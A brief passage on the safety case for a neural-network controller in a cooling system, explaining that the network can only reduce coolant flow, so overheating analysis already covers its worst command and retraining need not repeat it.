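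- An engineer calculates whether full flow of very cold coolant could crack the vessel. The network can't cause this failure, because it can only reduce the flow, but the conventional controllers can.

The overheating analysis already assumes the worst command the network can give, so the owner could retrain the network without repeating the analysis, as long as the limit and the equipment around it stayed the same.
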